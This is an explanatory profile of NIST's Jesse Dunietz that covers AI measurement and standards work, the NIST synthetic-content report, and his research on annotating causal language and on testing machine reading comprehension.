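# Jesse Dunietz on AI Evaluation and Measurement, from Language Research to NIST

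## Who Jesse Dunietz is and what the job at NIST involves

Jesse Dunietz is a computational linguist, or computer scientist who works on human language, and leads the AI Standards and Guidelines Group at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST is the measurement institute of the US Department of Commerce. Its staff practise metrology, the science of defining a quantity, measuring it and stating the uncertainty of the result. With AI, the defining is often the hard part. "Understanding a text" and "trustworthy" have no agreed definition, as a metre does, so someone has to decide what they mean before anyone can measure them. Dunietz has worked on versions of this problem, first as a researcher and then in government.

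### From language research to government

Dunietz has a bachelor's degree from MIT and a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University, both in computer science. According to a speaker biography, the OECD's *Jesse Dunietz*, he researched natural language processing (getting computers to analyse or produce human language) and annotation (marking text by hand with labels) at both universities, at Google and at a small startup. The startup was Elemental Cognition. In NPR's *FOJBI Friday* (2016), a profile in his own words, he described his doctoral work as getting computers to figure out what people mean when they write about cause and effect. He argued in 2020 that researchers should define comprehension before they test machines for it, both in a paper with colleagues and in an MIT Technology Review essay, *The field of natural language processing is chasing the wrong goal*.

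In 2016, Dunietz told NPR that he hoped to teach computer science, support research in the physical sciences and help scientists talk to non-scientists. He did not list government among his plans, but he later entered it through a fellowship of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) that places scientists in federal agencies. At the State Department, he led the international work on AI and human rights. He then moved to NIST, where his work has covered international engagement on AI, technical help on AI policy, and standards. AI Standards Hub's *Jesse Dunietz* gives an earlier title, "AI Standards, Policy, and International Engagement Lead", while NIST's *AI Standards and Guidelines Group Staff* lists him as group leader. The OECD's AI policy site also lists him as a member of an expert group on AI incidents.

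### Science writing, and a lesson about measurement

In 2012 Dunietz, then a graduate student, went to a talk on the troubles of science in American public life. The speaker urged scientists to connect with the public but had little to offer when a student asked whether anyone was going to teach them how. So Dunietz and two fellow students, Ardon Shorr and Adona Iosif, built the training themselves, as he later recounted in a guest post for the Genetics Society of America. Their organisation, Public Communication for Researchers, taught Carnegie Mellon graduate students to write op-eds and give public talks, and put some of them on camera with mock television hosts.

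His own articles from those years deal more directly with language technology. *How Big Data Creates False Confidence* (2016), written for the science magazine Nautilus, is about what goes wrong when people trust a measurement because it uses a lot of data. His main example is Google Ngrams, a tool that plots how often a phrase occurs in Google's scanned books, which make up about 4 percent of all books ever published. Researchers had used it to argue that Americans were growing more individualistic and that moral ideals were fading. But the collection holds roughly one copy of each book, so *The Lord of the Rings* counts no more than an obscure work on witchcraft trials in Bavaria. The name "Lanny" looks very popular for two decades because Upton Sinclair wrote 11 novels about a character called Lanny Budd. Scientific articles also take up a growing share of the collection from the 1960s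 on, which shifts the word counts even if the culture hasn't changed.

The other case in the article is Google Flu Trends, released in 2008. It counted words such as "fever" and "cough" in millions of searches to estimate how many people had flu, two weeks ahead of official figures. Its backers first put its accuracy at 97 percent. It then missed the swine flu pandemic of spring and summer 2009, because it had largely been tracking winter rather than flu, and it overshot the 2013 peak by 140 percent. Almost any search term, including "snow", could count as a sign of flu. Google's auto-complete feature made the problem worse by changing what people typed.

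Specialists in testing would call this a failure of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the concept it is said to measure, though Dunietz does not use the term there. Construct validity is separate from reliability, the degree to which a measurement gives consistent results when repeated. Suppose a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks or questions on which testers score and compare AI systems, has 500 algebra problems, and a model solves 480 of them on Monday and 480 again on Tuesday. The reliability looks excellent, but if the answers had leaked into the model's training data, the score may reflect memory more than algebra, and the construct validity is poor. Christina Knight, a former adviser at the US AI Safety Institute, said in an interview, Frazier, Knight and Patja's *Christina Knight on AI Safety Institutes and Testing Frontier AI Models* (2025), that a model can answer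 every question on a leaked test and then do badly on a new one with very similar questions.

In a second Nautilus article, on the limits of machine learning, Dunietz wrote that no learning algorithm can be good at learning everything. This is also a reason to be cautious about benchmarks, because an algorithm that does well on one kind of pattern may not do well on another.

### Voluntary standards, and two AI programmes under one roof

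NIST's mission is to promote American innovation and competitiveness by advancing "measurement science, standards, and technology", according to the opening slide of *AI Innovation Lab* (2024) by Elham Tabassi, then its chief AI adviser. NIST writes voluntary guidelines, such as its AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, but does not issue most standards itself. NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026), a set of webinar slides with no named presenter, distinguishes guidelines from standards in the strict sense, which are documents that interested parties agree on by consensus and a recognised body approves. According to the slides, much of the work on AI standards happens in a joint committee of two international bodies, ISO and IEC. NIST staff do research before a standard exists, take part in the committees, and help people apply the finished standard.

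In the American system, private industry leads on standards, and the government is one participant among many. NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024) favours voluntary standards because most standards have an effect only if organisations choose to adopt them, which they do when they find a standard useful and workable. Governments can still write a voluntary standard into regulation, and regulators already look to standards bodies to turn broad principles into something a company can carry out. This came up when Dunietz spoke to AAAS fellows in June 2025. A short summary of the session, AAAS STPF AI Policy Affinity Group's *Career Chat with Jesse Dunietz (NIST)* (2025), records the view that the EU's AI Act would run into severe difficulty for lack of standards on risk management, but does not make clear whether Dunietz or the fellows held that view.

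Two parts of NIST work on AI, and outsiders often confuse them. The older is the Information Technology Laboratory, which includes Dunietz's group. The newer began as the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), which Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced in November 2023, just after Britain set up its own. By Knight's account in the interview with Frazier and colleagues, AISI was never a regulator. It had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release, and focused on dangers to national security and public safety from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that help build other models in harmful ways. In June 2025 the administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

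NIST's March 2026 slides describe the work of both the Laboratory and CAISI. The Laboratory develops ways of measuring whether AI systems are trustworthy, publishes guidance, works on standards and supports particular sectors such as manufacturing. CAISI evaluates particular AI systems, both American and foreign, with early access to new models under voluntary agreements. It also coordinates national-security testing with other agencies. Their work overlaps, since CAISI also contributes to the measurement science of evaluation.

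The OECD biography lists Dunietz in the NIST AI Innovation Lab, part of the Information Technology Laboratory, and a second profile from AI Standards Hub lists him in the larger Laboratory. Neither places him in AISI, though a report connects him to it.

### The report on synthetic content

NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (NIST AI 100-4, 2024) covers images, text, audio and video that AI has generated or significantly altered. NIST's catalogue entry lists Bilva Chandra, Dunietz, Kathleen Roberts, Yooyoung Lee, Peter Fontana and George Awad as authors. NIST prints no affiliations beside the names, so the list doesn't show whether the Laboratory and AISI wrote it together.

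The circumstances suggest that both worked on the report. In June 2024, slides by AISI's director, Elizabeth Kelly, listed guidance on detecting synthetic content among the institute's tasks. Tabassi's accompanying slides show Lee, Fontana and Awad together on an evaluation team in the AI Innovation Lab. That October, AISI's *Frontier Research on Mitigating Risks from Synthetic Content* invited research on the risks the report covers. The law firm Baker McKenzie credited AISI with announcing the final version on 20 November, while a NIST page (2025) credits the release to NIST as a whole. These accounts are compatible because AISI was part of NIST. Joint work is the most likely explanation, but the evidence establishes only that Dunietz co-wrote a report that AISI promoted.

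The report covers two families of tools. Provenance tracking records where content came from, either in a watermark embedded in the pixels or words or in metadata, a separate record that travels with the file. Detection looks for those records or for other signs that AI made the content. NIST recommends no single score for watermarks. Testers can measure how accurately a detector finds the mark in unaltered content, whether the mark survives compression and resists deliberate removal or forgery, and how much it degrades the picture or text. Testing of metadata schemes was less advanced, and existing evaluations examined possible harms but not benefits.

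Detectors have the same validity problem. They tend to do best on output from the generators that supplied their training examples, yet people also use them on output from new ones. A test set drawn only from familiar generators therefore measures something narrower than the ability to tell AI content from human content, and the authors advise including generators that weren't in the detector's training data. They also want the test material to match real use in subject, language, length and the ordinary damage to files when they are sent.

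Many studies report a detector's overall accuracy or its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen synthetic item above a randomly chosen authentic one. These figures balance missed fakes against false alarms, but a false alarm can do far more damage. Students have been wrongly accused of cheating because of text detectors. Some researchers therefore fix the false positive rate, the share of human-made items that the detector wrongly flags, at a very low level and report how many fakes the detector still catches. Among 9,500 essays that students wrote themselves, a false positive rate of 1 percent produces 95 wrongful accusations, while a rate of 0.01 percent, the level NIST gives as an example, produces about one.

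Even so, the paper does not say what score is good enough, because an AUROC of 0.95 might suit one use and be reckless in another, depending on what decision follows. Tests against attackers are also only as good as the attacks the testers thought to try. Some defences held against one set of attacks and failed against another. The paper concluded in November 2024 that nobody had fully examined how well many of these techniques work, and that none of them is a complete solution on its own.

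### The plan for AI standards

*A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (NIST AI 100-5, 2025) is closer to Dunietz's daily job. NIST's catalogue page for the April 2025 edition lists Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts as authors and describes the changes since July 2024 as "minor editorial updates". But President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required the plan, and the Department of Commerce developed it with the State Department and other agencies, so its positions are the government's and we cannot simply attribute them to Dunietz.

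The plan calls for more research before standards-writing starts, wider participation (including from poorer countries and from outside industry), and international agreement on what standards are for. Its most useful part is a ranking of topics by how urgent and how ready they are. NIST's 2024 text puts terminology, testing methods, security and the sharing of information about models and data in the top tier because they are both urgently needed and ready. Energy use and shared test datasets rank lower because they need more groundwork, and techniques for explaining a model's decisions rank last.

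NIST prefers standards that state what result a system must achieve and leave the method open. Writing such a standard requires an agreed way to measure the result. Until one exists, organisations have to rely on process standards, which tell a company what steps to take but don't establish how well the system behaves. Shared methods of testing, evaluation, verification and validation, which NIST calls TEVV, are therefore a high priority. The plan lists "demonstrating construct validity" as one method with enough research behind it to standardise.

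NIST concedes in the same passage that red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and the study of AI's effects on people in realistic settings may need more work before they are ready for standards. People have to agree on what to test and how before they can agree on test datasets. Watermarking and synthetic content detection also need further study, which fits the findings of the other report. NIST ranked the topics by qualitative judgement, and the plan calls for a more rigorous way to tell when a topic is ready. A standard written before the science is ready may turn out "unhelpful, counterproductive, or even technically incoherent".

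The politics around the plan have changed more than its technical priorities. The 2024 text includes a box on human rights, the field Dunietz had led at the State Department, and discusses the needs of low- and middle-income countries at length. The 2026 slides from NIST refer to American dominance and countering adversaries' influence, but keep the three tiers almost unchanged. Dunietz's own recent slides, *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, report that people who work on AI standards want some standards as soon as possible and want a much wider range of experts to help write them. His group is trying to meet both demands through the Zero Drafts project, in which NIST prepares a preliminary standard with public input and then offers it to a standards body.

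## Doctoral research on how English expresses cause and effect

At Carnegie Mellon, Dunietz worked with Lori Levin and Jaime Carbonell on programs that find statements of cause and effect in English text. Such a program would help people who read to learn what causes or prevents something, such as a symptom or a political event. The task is hard because English has many ways to state a cause. A writer can use a verb ("promotes"), a conjunction ("because"), a preposition ("he died from a blocked artery"), an adjective ("contingent on") or a longer pattern such as "opens the way for".

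Most semantic parsers of the time could not handle this variety. They looked for a trigger, usually a single word that signals a relationship, and then for the phrases it relates. They learned from collections of hand-labelled text, each limited to certain kinds of trigger. PropBank covered mainly verbs, and the Penn Discourse Treebank covered conjunctions and adverbs. FrameNet was broader, but its triggers still had to be words or fixed phrases that act like words. In *Automatically Tagging Constructions of Causation and Their Slot-Fillers* (2017), Dunietz, Levin and Carbonell found that the Penn Discourse Treebank's scheme could at least partly represent 9 percent of the distinct causal expressions in their own data. FrameNet's could at least partly represent 69 percent, but often under categories unrelated to causation.

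### Marking up a sentence

"Such swelling can impede breathing" is an easy case. The connective, the word or words that signal the causal relationship, is "impede". The cause is "such swelling" and the effect is "breathing". The label is "inhibit" rather than "facilitate" because the swelling hinders breathing. The connective includes only words that occur in every use of the pattern, so it excludes "can", since "swelling impedes breathing" also works.

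"Judy's comments were so offensive that I left" is a harder case. A parser limited to single-word triggers would have to choose "so", but "so" only intensifies "offensive". The causal meaning comes from "so" together with the clause that follows. The signal is therefore the whole pattern "so X that Y". The cause is "so offensive" and the effect is "I left", which means "so" belongs to both the signal and the cause.

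Construction grammar, a school of linguistics, treats a pattern like this as a basic unit of language, called a construction, which pairs a form with a meaning. Constructions range from single words, such as the verb "push", to loose patterns such as "so X that Y", which means "X to an extreme that causes Y". Earlier software based on this theory usually built its entire analysis of a sentence out of constructions. Dunietz and colleagues kept an ordinary grammatical parser and added a layer for the constructions that carry meaning directly.

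### Getting two people to agree

A program needs consistently labelled examples to learn from, but philosophers still disagree about what causation is. *Annotating Causal Language Using Corpus Lexicography of Constructions* (Dunietz, Levin and Carbonell, 2015) avoids that dispute by labelling causal language, which it defines as language that explicitly presents one thing as promoting or hindering another. The definition includes false claims such as "cancer causes smoking". It excludes "The bacon pizza is delicious" because the sentence doesn't explicitly present the bacon as the reason, though it may well be.

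They also left out several borderline groups. One was verbs like "kill", which means "cause to die" but builds the result into the verb. Counting such verbs would make nearly every transitive verb in English causal. Another was sentences like "Smoking is linked to cancer", which don't specify the kind of link. A third was sentences like "After I drank some water, I felt much better", which give only the order of events and leave the reader to infer that one caused the other.

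Annotators assigned each remaining instance one of four types. A consequence follows from its cause without emphasis on a decision ("we are in serious economic trouble because of inadequate regulation"). A motivation is a fact that leads someone to act ("we don't have much time, so let's move quickly"), while a purpose is an outcome someone hopes for ("to strengthen our company, we must set clearer policies"). An inference offers evidence ("This car was driven recently, because the hood is still hot"). The team had also hoped to separate causing from enabling, but annotators could reliably distinguish only promoting from hindering.

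At first the annotators had only a coding manual. The team spent several weeks training a woman with more than 30 years of experience in other annotation tasks, then compared her labels with Dunietz's on 201 sentences. She found the work "torturous" and still didn't trust her choices. So the team compiled a catalogue of 166 causal constructions. The entry for "prevents … from", for example, lists the relevant senses of the verb, the words to mark and the label "inhibit", and rules out purpose as a type. Another annotator with far less experience trained for about a day, and he and Dunietz then labelled 260 new sentences.

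| What the two annotators had to agree on | Manual only | With catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Which words form the connective (F1) | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Promoting or hindering (κ) | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Type of causation (κ) | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| Extent of the cause and effect phrases (F1) | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Which phrase plays which role (κ) | 0.92 | 0.98 |

F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of one annotator's marks that the other also made, and recall R is the same share with the annotators swapped. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for chance agreement. If two people agree on a share p of cases and would agree on a share e by chance, then κ = (p − e)/(1 − e), so 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

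The jump from 0.25 to 0.82 on types is striking. With the manual alone, annotators had to decide afresh whether each possible connective was causal, keeping all the special cases in mind. Most of that effort was redundant, because a given connective behaves much the same way each time. The catalogue let the team make each hard decision once, after discussion, and then reuse it.

Some of the gain may come from the test itself, though, because both the annotators and the sentences changed between rounds. The authors acknowledge that the new sentences could exaggerate the improvement. Purposes made up 21 of the 69 instances in the second set, against 4 of 88 in the first, and they may be easier to recognise. The perfect score on promoting or hindering is less impressive than it looks because the catalogue supplies that label. For connectives, the gain is smaller if only exact matches count,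 from 0.66 to 0.70.

The catalogue makes labelling more reliable, but as Dunietz and colleagues acknowledge, high agreement doesn't establish that the categories are real. Two people can agree perfectly on an arbitrary rule if someone has written it down for them. Low agreement among untrained people doesn't show that the categories are empty either, since a baseball player uses physics with every swing and may still be unable to name the forces involved. They suggest judging a scheme by its usefulness, either for a practical task such as extracting information or for the hypotheses it prompts about language. In 2017 they listed a practical test, such as question answering, as future work, and their 2018 paper doesn't report one.

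### BECauSE 2.0 and the relations next to causation

In the first version of the team's labelled collection, the Bank of Effects and Causes Stated Explicitly (BECauSE), annotators had to choose one meaning even when a sentence expressed two at once. For example, "let" can mean "allow to happen", which is causal, or "give permission", which isn't, or some of each. Annotators had to make an arbitrary choice like this in 210 instances.

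Dunietz, Levin and Carbonell (2017), in *The BECauSE Corpus 2.0*, allowed annotators to record both meanings. They added seven relations that often share their wording with causation:

- time ("after")
- correlation ("the more he complained, the less his captors fed him")
- hypotheticals ("if")
- obligation or permission ("require", "permit")
- creation or termination ("the run on Bear Stearns created a crisis")
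- extremity or sufficiency ("so offensive that I left")
- context ("with supplies running low, we didn't even make a fire")

Annotators used a set of questions to decide whether such a sentence was also causal. Could a reader now answer a "why" question about the effect? Does the sentence put the cause before the effect in time? Would the effect have been just as likely without the cause? Would the claim be equally good with the cause and effect swapped? Can the sentence be paraphrased as "it is because of X that Y"?

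The new corpus has 5,380 sentences from newspapers, congressional hearings and a few journal texts. They contain 1,803 instances of causal language, and 587 of these also express one of the seven relations. Another 583 instances use a pattern that can be causal but isn't there. The first version had 1,099 causal instances in 4,161 sentences. The number of causal instances grew much faster than the amount of text, at least partly because the definition had widened.

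On a sample of 260 sentences, the two main annotators agreed with an F1 of 0.77 on causal connectives and 0.89 on the overlapping relations. The authors compare the 0.77 with the earlier exact-match score of 0.70 and attribute the increase to clearer guidelines, though they note that the samples may have differed by chance. Agreement on the type of causation fell from 0.80 to 0.70, even though the new scheme had dropped inference as a type.

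The corpus also led to the kind of hypotheses about language hoped for in the 2015 paper. About five in six of the "if" conditionals were causal, and nearly 45 percent of causal instances concerned someone's motivation or purpose, though texts about politics and economics probably inflate that figure. Some cases were still hard to annotate. "For us to succeed, we all have to cooperate" implies both that cooperation enables success and that wanting success makes cooperation necessary. The annotators also still had to mark a sentence as causal or not when it only hinted at causation.

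Cao (2022), in *An Analysis of Causal Language Constructions in Diverse Discourse Data*, adapted Dunietz's 2018 version of the catalogue to label a new corpus. The labels distinguish between causing, enabling and preventing, a distinction the 2015 annotators couldn't make reliably.

### Causeway: patterns, then a filter

The team trained Causeway, its first automatic tagger, on the original BECauSE corpus. Causeway had two versions, Causeway-S (for syntax) and Causeway-L (for lexical, or word-based, patterns), and both worked in four stages.

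Given the sentence "I worry because I care", Causeway-S stores its grammatical structure: a main verb ("worry"), a second verb that depends on it ("care"), and "because" attached to the second verb. Any new sentence with the same structure becomes a candidate. Causeway-L stores only the word order: some words, then "because", then more words.

The next stage finds the cause and the effect. Causeway-S already has the main word of each from the skeleton and adds the words that depend on it. Causeway-L labels each word as cause, effect or neither, using a conditional random field, a statistical model for labeling sequences.

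Using these patterns, Causeway-L found 91 percent of the true connectives before any filtering, but only 8 percent of its candidates were correct. A third stage therefore averages the estimates of three classifiers: one trained on all connectives, one trained on the connective in question, and one that always gives that connective's most frequent answer. It keeps candidates whose average is above 0.45. Finally, the program deletes small connectives inside larger ones, such as the "to" in "cause X to Y".

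The baseline recorded which combinations of connective and grammatical position were causal more often than not in the training data. Its tags were right 88 percent of the time, but it found only 21 percent of the connectives, for an F1 of 33.8 on a scale of 100. Causeway-L scored 47.9 and Causeway-S scored 51.8. Adding the baseline's output to Causeway-S's raised the score to 55.2.

Most of the errors came from ordinary words. "To" accounted for 20 to 25 percent of the false alarms and misses, and "if", "for", "so" and a few others caused about 40 percent of the rest. Causeway-S scored nearly as well on complex constructions (48) as overall, which supports the case for looking beyond single words. Rare patterns were another weakness. The annotators were still finding a new construction every two or three documents when they finished, and about half of the connective types never matched any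 pattern. Causeway-S also depended heavily on its parser. On the newspaper portion with hand-checked grammar, its score rose from 45.7 to 56.0.

### DeepCx: one decision at a time

*DeepCx* (Dunietz, Carbonell and Levin, 2018) replaced the stored patterns with a neural network that builds each causal instance word by word. Its worked example is "Well, they moved because of the schools".

The program goes through the sentence from left to right and decides whether each word starts a connective. "Well", "they" and "moved" don't. "Because" does, so the program opens a new causal instance and compares "because" with the words to its left, nearest first. It adds "moved" and "they" to the effect and leaves out "well". It then compares "because" with the words to its right, adding "of" to the connective and "the" and "schools" to the cause. Finally, it checks whether "of", "the" or "schools" starts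 another connective, and none does.

Each of these decisions is called a transition. The network chooses the most probable one based on the words on either side, the parts of the instance found so far, the earlier decisions and the grammatical path between the two words being compared. It summarises most of this information with LSTMs, a type of network for sequences.

| System, tested on a later version of BECauSE | Precision | Recall | F1 for connectives |
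|---|---|---|---|
| Causeway-L, best configuration | 63.4 | 45.1 | 52.5 |
| Causeway-S, best configuration | 62.8 | 46.2 | 53.1 |
| DeepCx | 63.4 | 55.8 | 59.2 |
| DeepCx, known connectives only | 65.4 | 56.5 | 60.5 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from recall, as DeepCx found connectives that Causeway missed. DeepCx could also tag connectives absent from its training data. Some of these tags were sensible, such as "catalyst for", which the annotators had arguably overlooked, but others were mistakes, such as "is insanity", "eight" and the dollar sign. Restricting DeepCx to known connectives removed these mistakes and slightly raised its score. By comparison, two trained people had reached 77 on the same kind of task.

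Finding the exact cause and effect phrases remained difficult. DeepCx scored 43.9 on causes and 41.0 on effects, and when the researchers supplied the correct connectives, the scores rose to 73.5 and 67.8. Roughly half of the shortfall therefore came from errors in identifying connectives. The researchers were surprised that removing the grammatical path made no difference to connective scores, because they had built DeepCx on top of a parser to get that information.

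DeepCx also could not identify causal links that no word signals, as in "I can't come; I have rehearsal", or links between a cause and effect in separate sentences. Readers make such connections all the time, and Dunietz's later work on causal questions about stories depends on them.

### How language models do at the task

These scores are now outdated. The 2026 survey *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* still cites BECauSE 2.0, but researchers now mostly test general-purpose language models, often on text with unstated causes.

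*Benchmarking LLMs for Pairwise Causal Discovery in Biomedical and Multi-Domain Contexts* (Anuyah, Shajee-Mohan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 open models on material from 12 datasets. The best average score was 49.6 percent for detecting whether a text states a causal link and 47.1 percent for extracting the cause and effect. For *PubMedCausal* (2026), Kunle-John, Paul and colleagues labelled 30,000 short passages from biomedical abstracts. The best model using only a prompt, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, reached an F1 of only 0.41 at detection, mainly because seven in ten of the passages it flagged weren't causal. PubMedBERT, an older kind of model that the researchers trained on half of the corpus, reached 0.74. On extraction, the best prompted model scored 0.68 under a lenient measure that accepts phrases of similar meaning, so this isn't comparable with DeepCx's score.

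Both studies used models such as Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and versions of DeepSeek-R1, which are well behind the leading models of late 2026, so the results are poor evidence of what the best systems can do now.

Models usually identify causal relationships better when the text is explicit. In *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025), models generally did better with words like "because" than with wording that only implied a cause. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025), F1 was about half as high on the texts that named the relevant events least explicitly as on those that named them most explicitly. But causal words can also mislead models. The best detector in Anuyah and colleagues' benchmark scored 48 percent on single sentences with causal markers and 66 percent on those without, probably because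 the non-causal examples in the marked set also contained causal words, as in "The cause of the rash is unknown". Causeway had similar trouble with "to" and "if".

The definition of "causal" still varies between tests. Anuyah and colleagues told annotators to reject reported claims such as "Scientists believe X causes Y", which the BECauSE scheme would accept because the sentence presents X as a cause. Kunle-John and colleagues classed an example with "Consequently" as implicit, although many readers would call that word an explicit signal. Their annotators agreed on whether a causal relation was present in 90 percent of passages, but κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.48. Most passages contained no causal relation, so chance alone would produce about 81 percent agreement. A panel settled the disputed cases before the researchers scored any model.

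## The 2020 argument that tests should begin by defining comprehension

After the doctorate, Dunietz worked at Elemental Cognition, an AI research company led by David Ferrucci, and turned from sentences that state a cause to stories that leave most causes unstated. Researchers usually tested a program's understanding of a text with machine reading comprehension, in which it reads a passage and answers questions about it. By 2020 neural networks matched or beat people on some of these tests, but they still made baffling mistakes and often failed on new data. Many researchers responded by writing harder questions. In *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension*, Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues (2020) compared this to an aspiring sprinter choosing gym exercises only because they look hard.

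"To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension" mainly argues that difficulty is a weak proxy for usefulness. One example is a program that helps people decide whether a legal threat is worth taking to a lawyer. A landowner writes that a hunter followed a deer onto private land, stepped on an old wall that crumbled, broke a wrist and now wants $10,000. The program needs to work out whose land the hunter was on, whether the wall was already in disrepair and whether the hunter has sued yet. Most people would find these questions easy, but a program that gets them wrong is no help to the landowner, regardless of how many steps of reasoning they take.

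Dunietz and coauthors argued that test designers should first specify the content a system must understand for some class of uses, and then write questions that cover it. They used "content" to mean the information that a passage expresses, implies or relies on.

### Where test questions came from

Researchers got most questions by asking people to write some about a passage. Without much guidance, people tend to write questions that a program can answer by matching words. Later designers therefore made the questions harder. HotpotQA requires the reader to combine several facts, DROP requires arithmetic, and Cosmos QA requires common sense. Dunietz and colleagues accepted that some of these harder questions are probably useful. But people write about what interests them and skip what seems obvious, even though a program may not know it.

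Other designers collected real questions from search engines or Reddit, then looked for documents that answered them. A question written before the passage was chosen usually concerns only a small part of it, so most of the passage goes untested. This is the authors' weakest objection by their own standard, since a search query is at least something that somebody wanted to know. They agreed that these datasets suit systems that answer common queries.

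Exams for humans don't test what nearly every human already knows. RACE, for example, is a dataset of English reading exercises for Chinese school students. An examiner has no reason to ask a teenager whether a man driving a car is inside it, but the question may be worth asking a program.

Programs can also generate questions, for example by blanking out a name in a news summary or following links through a database of facts. The authors thought this approach was promising because an algorithm could in theory work through a list of important content. They described their own proposal as a question-generating algorithm for humans to run. The existing generators had no such list. bAbI, a set of tiny simulated stories, came closest because some of its tasks cover time, position and motivation.

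### Four kinds of question about Rover the dog

In place of these methods, the authors proposed a template of understanding, a set of question types stating the minimum a system should grasp from a class of texts. They wrote one for short stories, based on psychological research into what people follow as they read:

- Spatial: where are the people and things over time, and where do events happen?
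- Temporal: what happens, in what order, and how long does each state last?
- Causal: how do events and states lead mechanically to others?
- Motivational: how do characters' beliefs, desires and emotions lead to their actions?

Dunietz and his coauthors chose stories because many useful documents, including medical notes and customer complaints, contain them. They preferred fiction because a system can't look up what happens in a newly invented story. Their template sets only a minimum for comprehension and leaves out things like a story's message.

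In their worked example, it is raining, and Rover the dog runs out the door when Allie arrives. Rover feels the rain, barks, and runs right back inside. A trained annotator answers the template's questions in plain English. The annotator writes that Rover is in the yard from running out until running back in, and in the house after that. The annotator also writes that Allie arrives just before Rover goes out, and that it is still raining at the end.

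Why did Rover run back inside? No word in the story signals the reason, so the annotation scheme from Dunietz's doctorate would have nothing to mark. The authors read the question as a contrast: why did Rover run inside rather than stay put? The answer follows both possibilities in parallel:

1. If Rover runs inside, Rover will be inside, and otherwise Rover will be outside. This relies on a fact from the story (Rover is outside now) and a general rule (running to a place gets you there).
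2. Inside, Rover will stay out of the rain, and outside Rover will get rained on. The fact is that it is raining, and the rule is that rain tends to fall on things outdoors but not indoors.
3. Rover would prefer not to get rained on, because most dogs prefer that.

The contrast determines what counts as an answer. An answer to "Why did Rover run inside rather than walk?" would need to explain the hurry. Mechanical causes work similarly, except that the chain ends in an event or state instead of a preference. For example, a plant looks brown rather than green because it is unhealthy rather than healthy, and it is unhealthy because it gets little light rather than a lot.

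Annotators may still differ in how far they take an explanation. One may stop at saying that dogs dislike rain, while another adds that they dislike getting wet. Dunietz and his coauthors suggested merging several annotators' answers into one scoring guide and giving more weight to facts that more of them mentioned.

Dunietz and his coauthors tried the annotation with five people and 12 stories. The annotators agreed more on the spatial answers when they first sketched each scene. For causes and motives, they cited similar facts and rules but divided the chains of explanation into different steps. The paper describes these results only in words, whereas Dunietz's doctoral papers had reported agreement scores for each part of their annotation. It is therefore still unclear how reliably people can apply the template.

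### The pilot test

The team took the first two narrative stories from a portion of RACE to test whether existing systems could answer such questions. One annotator drafted answers to the template's questions and turned each statement in those answers into a multiple-choice question. Several people then helped write the wrong options.

In one of the stories, a driver called Mr. Green asks an old man the way to the Sun Hotel. The old man offers to show him, rides along for twelve miles to his own house, and only then explains that the hotel is nine miles back. RACE includes the question of how far the hotel was from where the two men met (three miles). The new questions are more basic, such as who was in the car at each point, why the old man offered to come along, and what Mr. Green didn't know that let the trick work.

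The test had 201 questions in 98 "variant groups", usually pairs that ask for the same information in different words. A group counts as correct only if every answer in it is correct. The team gave the questions to two colleagues with non-technical degrees and to XLNet, a language model that they had further trained on RACE. On single questions, XLNet scored 37 percent, compared with 96 percent for the humans and 15 percent for guessing. On variant groups, the scores were 20, 93 and 4 percent. To compare these results fairly, we can calculate how much of the gap between guessing and human performance XLNet closed. It closed (37 − 15)/(96 − 15), or about 27 percent, on single questions and (20 − 4)/(93 − 4), or about 18 percent, on variant groups.

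| | XLNet | Chance | Humans | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All single questions | 37% | 15% | 96% | 27% |
| Spatial and temporal | 33% | 20% | 93% | 18% |
| Causal and motivational | 38% | 13% | 97% | 30% |
| All variant groups | 20% | 4% | 93% | 18% |
| Spatial and temporal | 14% | 5% | 90% | 11% |
| Causal and motivational | 23% | 5% | 95% | 20% |

Elemental Cognition's announcement of the paper reported the result as 20 percent of the questions, but that is the score for groups of questions. XLNet did relatively worse on "where" and "when" questions than on "why" questions, which sound harder.

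### How much the pilot shows

XLNet clearly did badly on this test, but the authors drew a broader conclusion, heading their results "Current MRC systems do not comprehend stories" (MRC stands for machine reading comprehension). They had tested only one system. They argued, plausibly, that the other leading models were similar enough to do no better, but they didn't check. The 201 questions also concern only two stories, so they are far from 201 independent pieces of evidence about stories in general. The human scores come from two colleagues.

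The wrong answers are a bigger problem. The team wrote them to mislead, even though the paper argues against choosing questions for their difficulty. Some changed a few words of the right answer, and others borrowed phrases from the relevant part of the passage. XLNet scored almost 82 percent on RACE's own questions and 37 percent on the new test, but the new test changed both the content and the wrong answers, and it usually offered more options. A fairer comparison would have put equally deceptive options on ordinary RACE questions. Without one, nobody can tell how much of the drop comes from missing knowledge about the story and how much from the misleading options.

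The authors also called XLNet's performance brittle, because its score fell 17 points between single questions and groups while the human score fell only 3. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because people who miss 4 percent of the questions can miss at most about 8 percent of the pairs, so their score could have fallen only about 4 points. A better sign of brittleness is that when XLNet got one wording right, it got the whole group right only about half the time (20/37).

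Guessing among an average of 5.1 options should succeed about 20 percent of the time. Dunietz and his colleagues put the chance score at 15 percent because they split longer lists into several smaller questions for XLNet and required it to answer all of them correctly. With 20 percent as the baseline, XLNet would have closed 22 percent of the gap instead of 27. XLNet does poorly with either baseline, and the exact percentages matter less than the large distance between its score and those of the two people.

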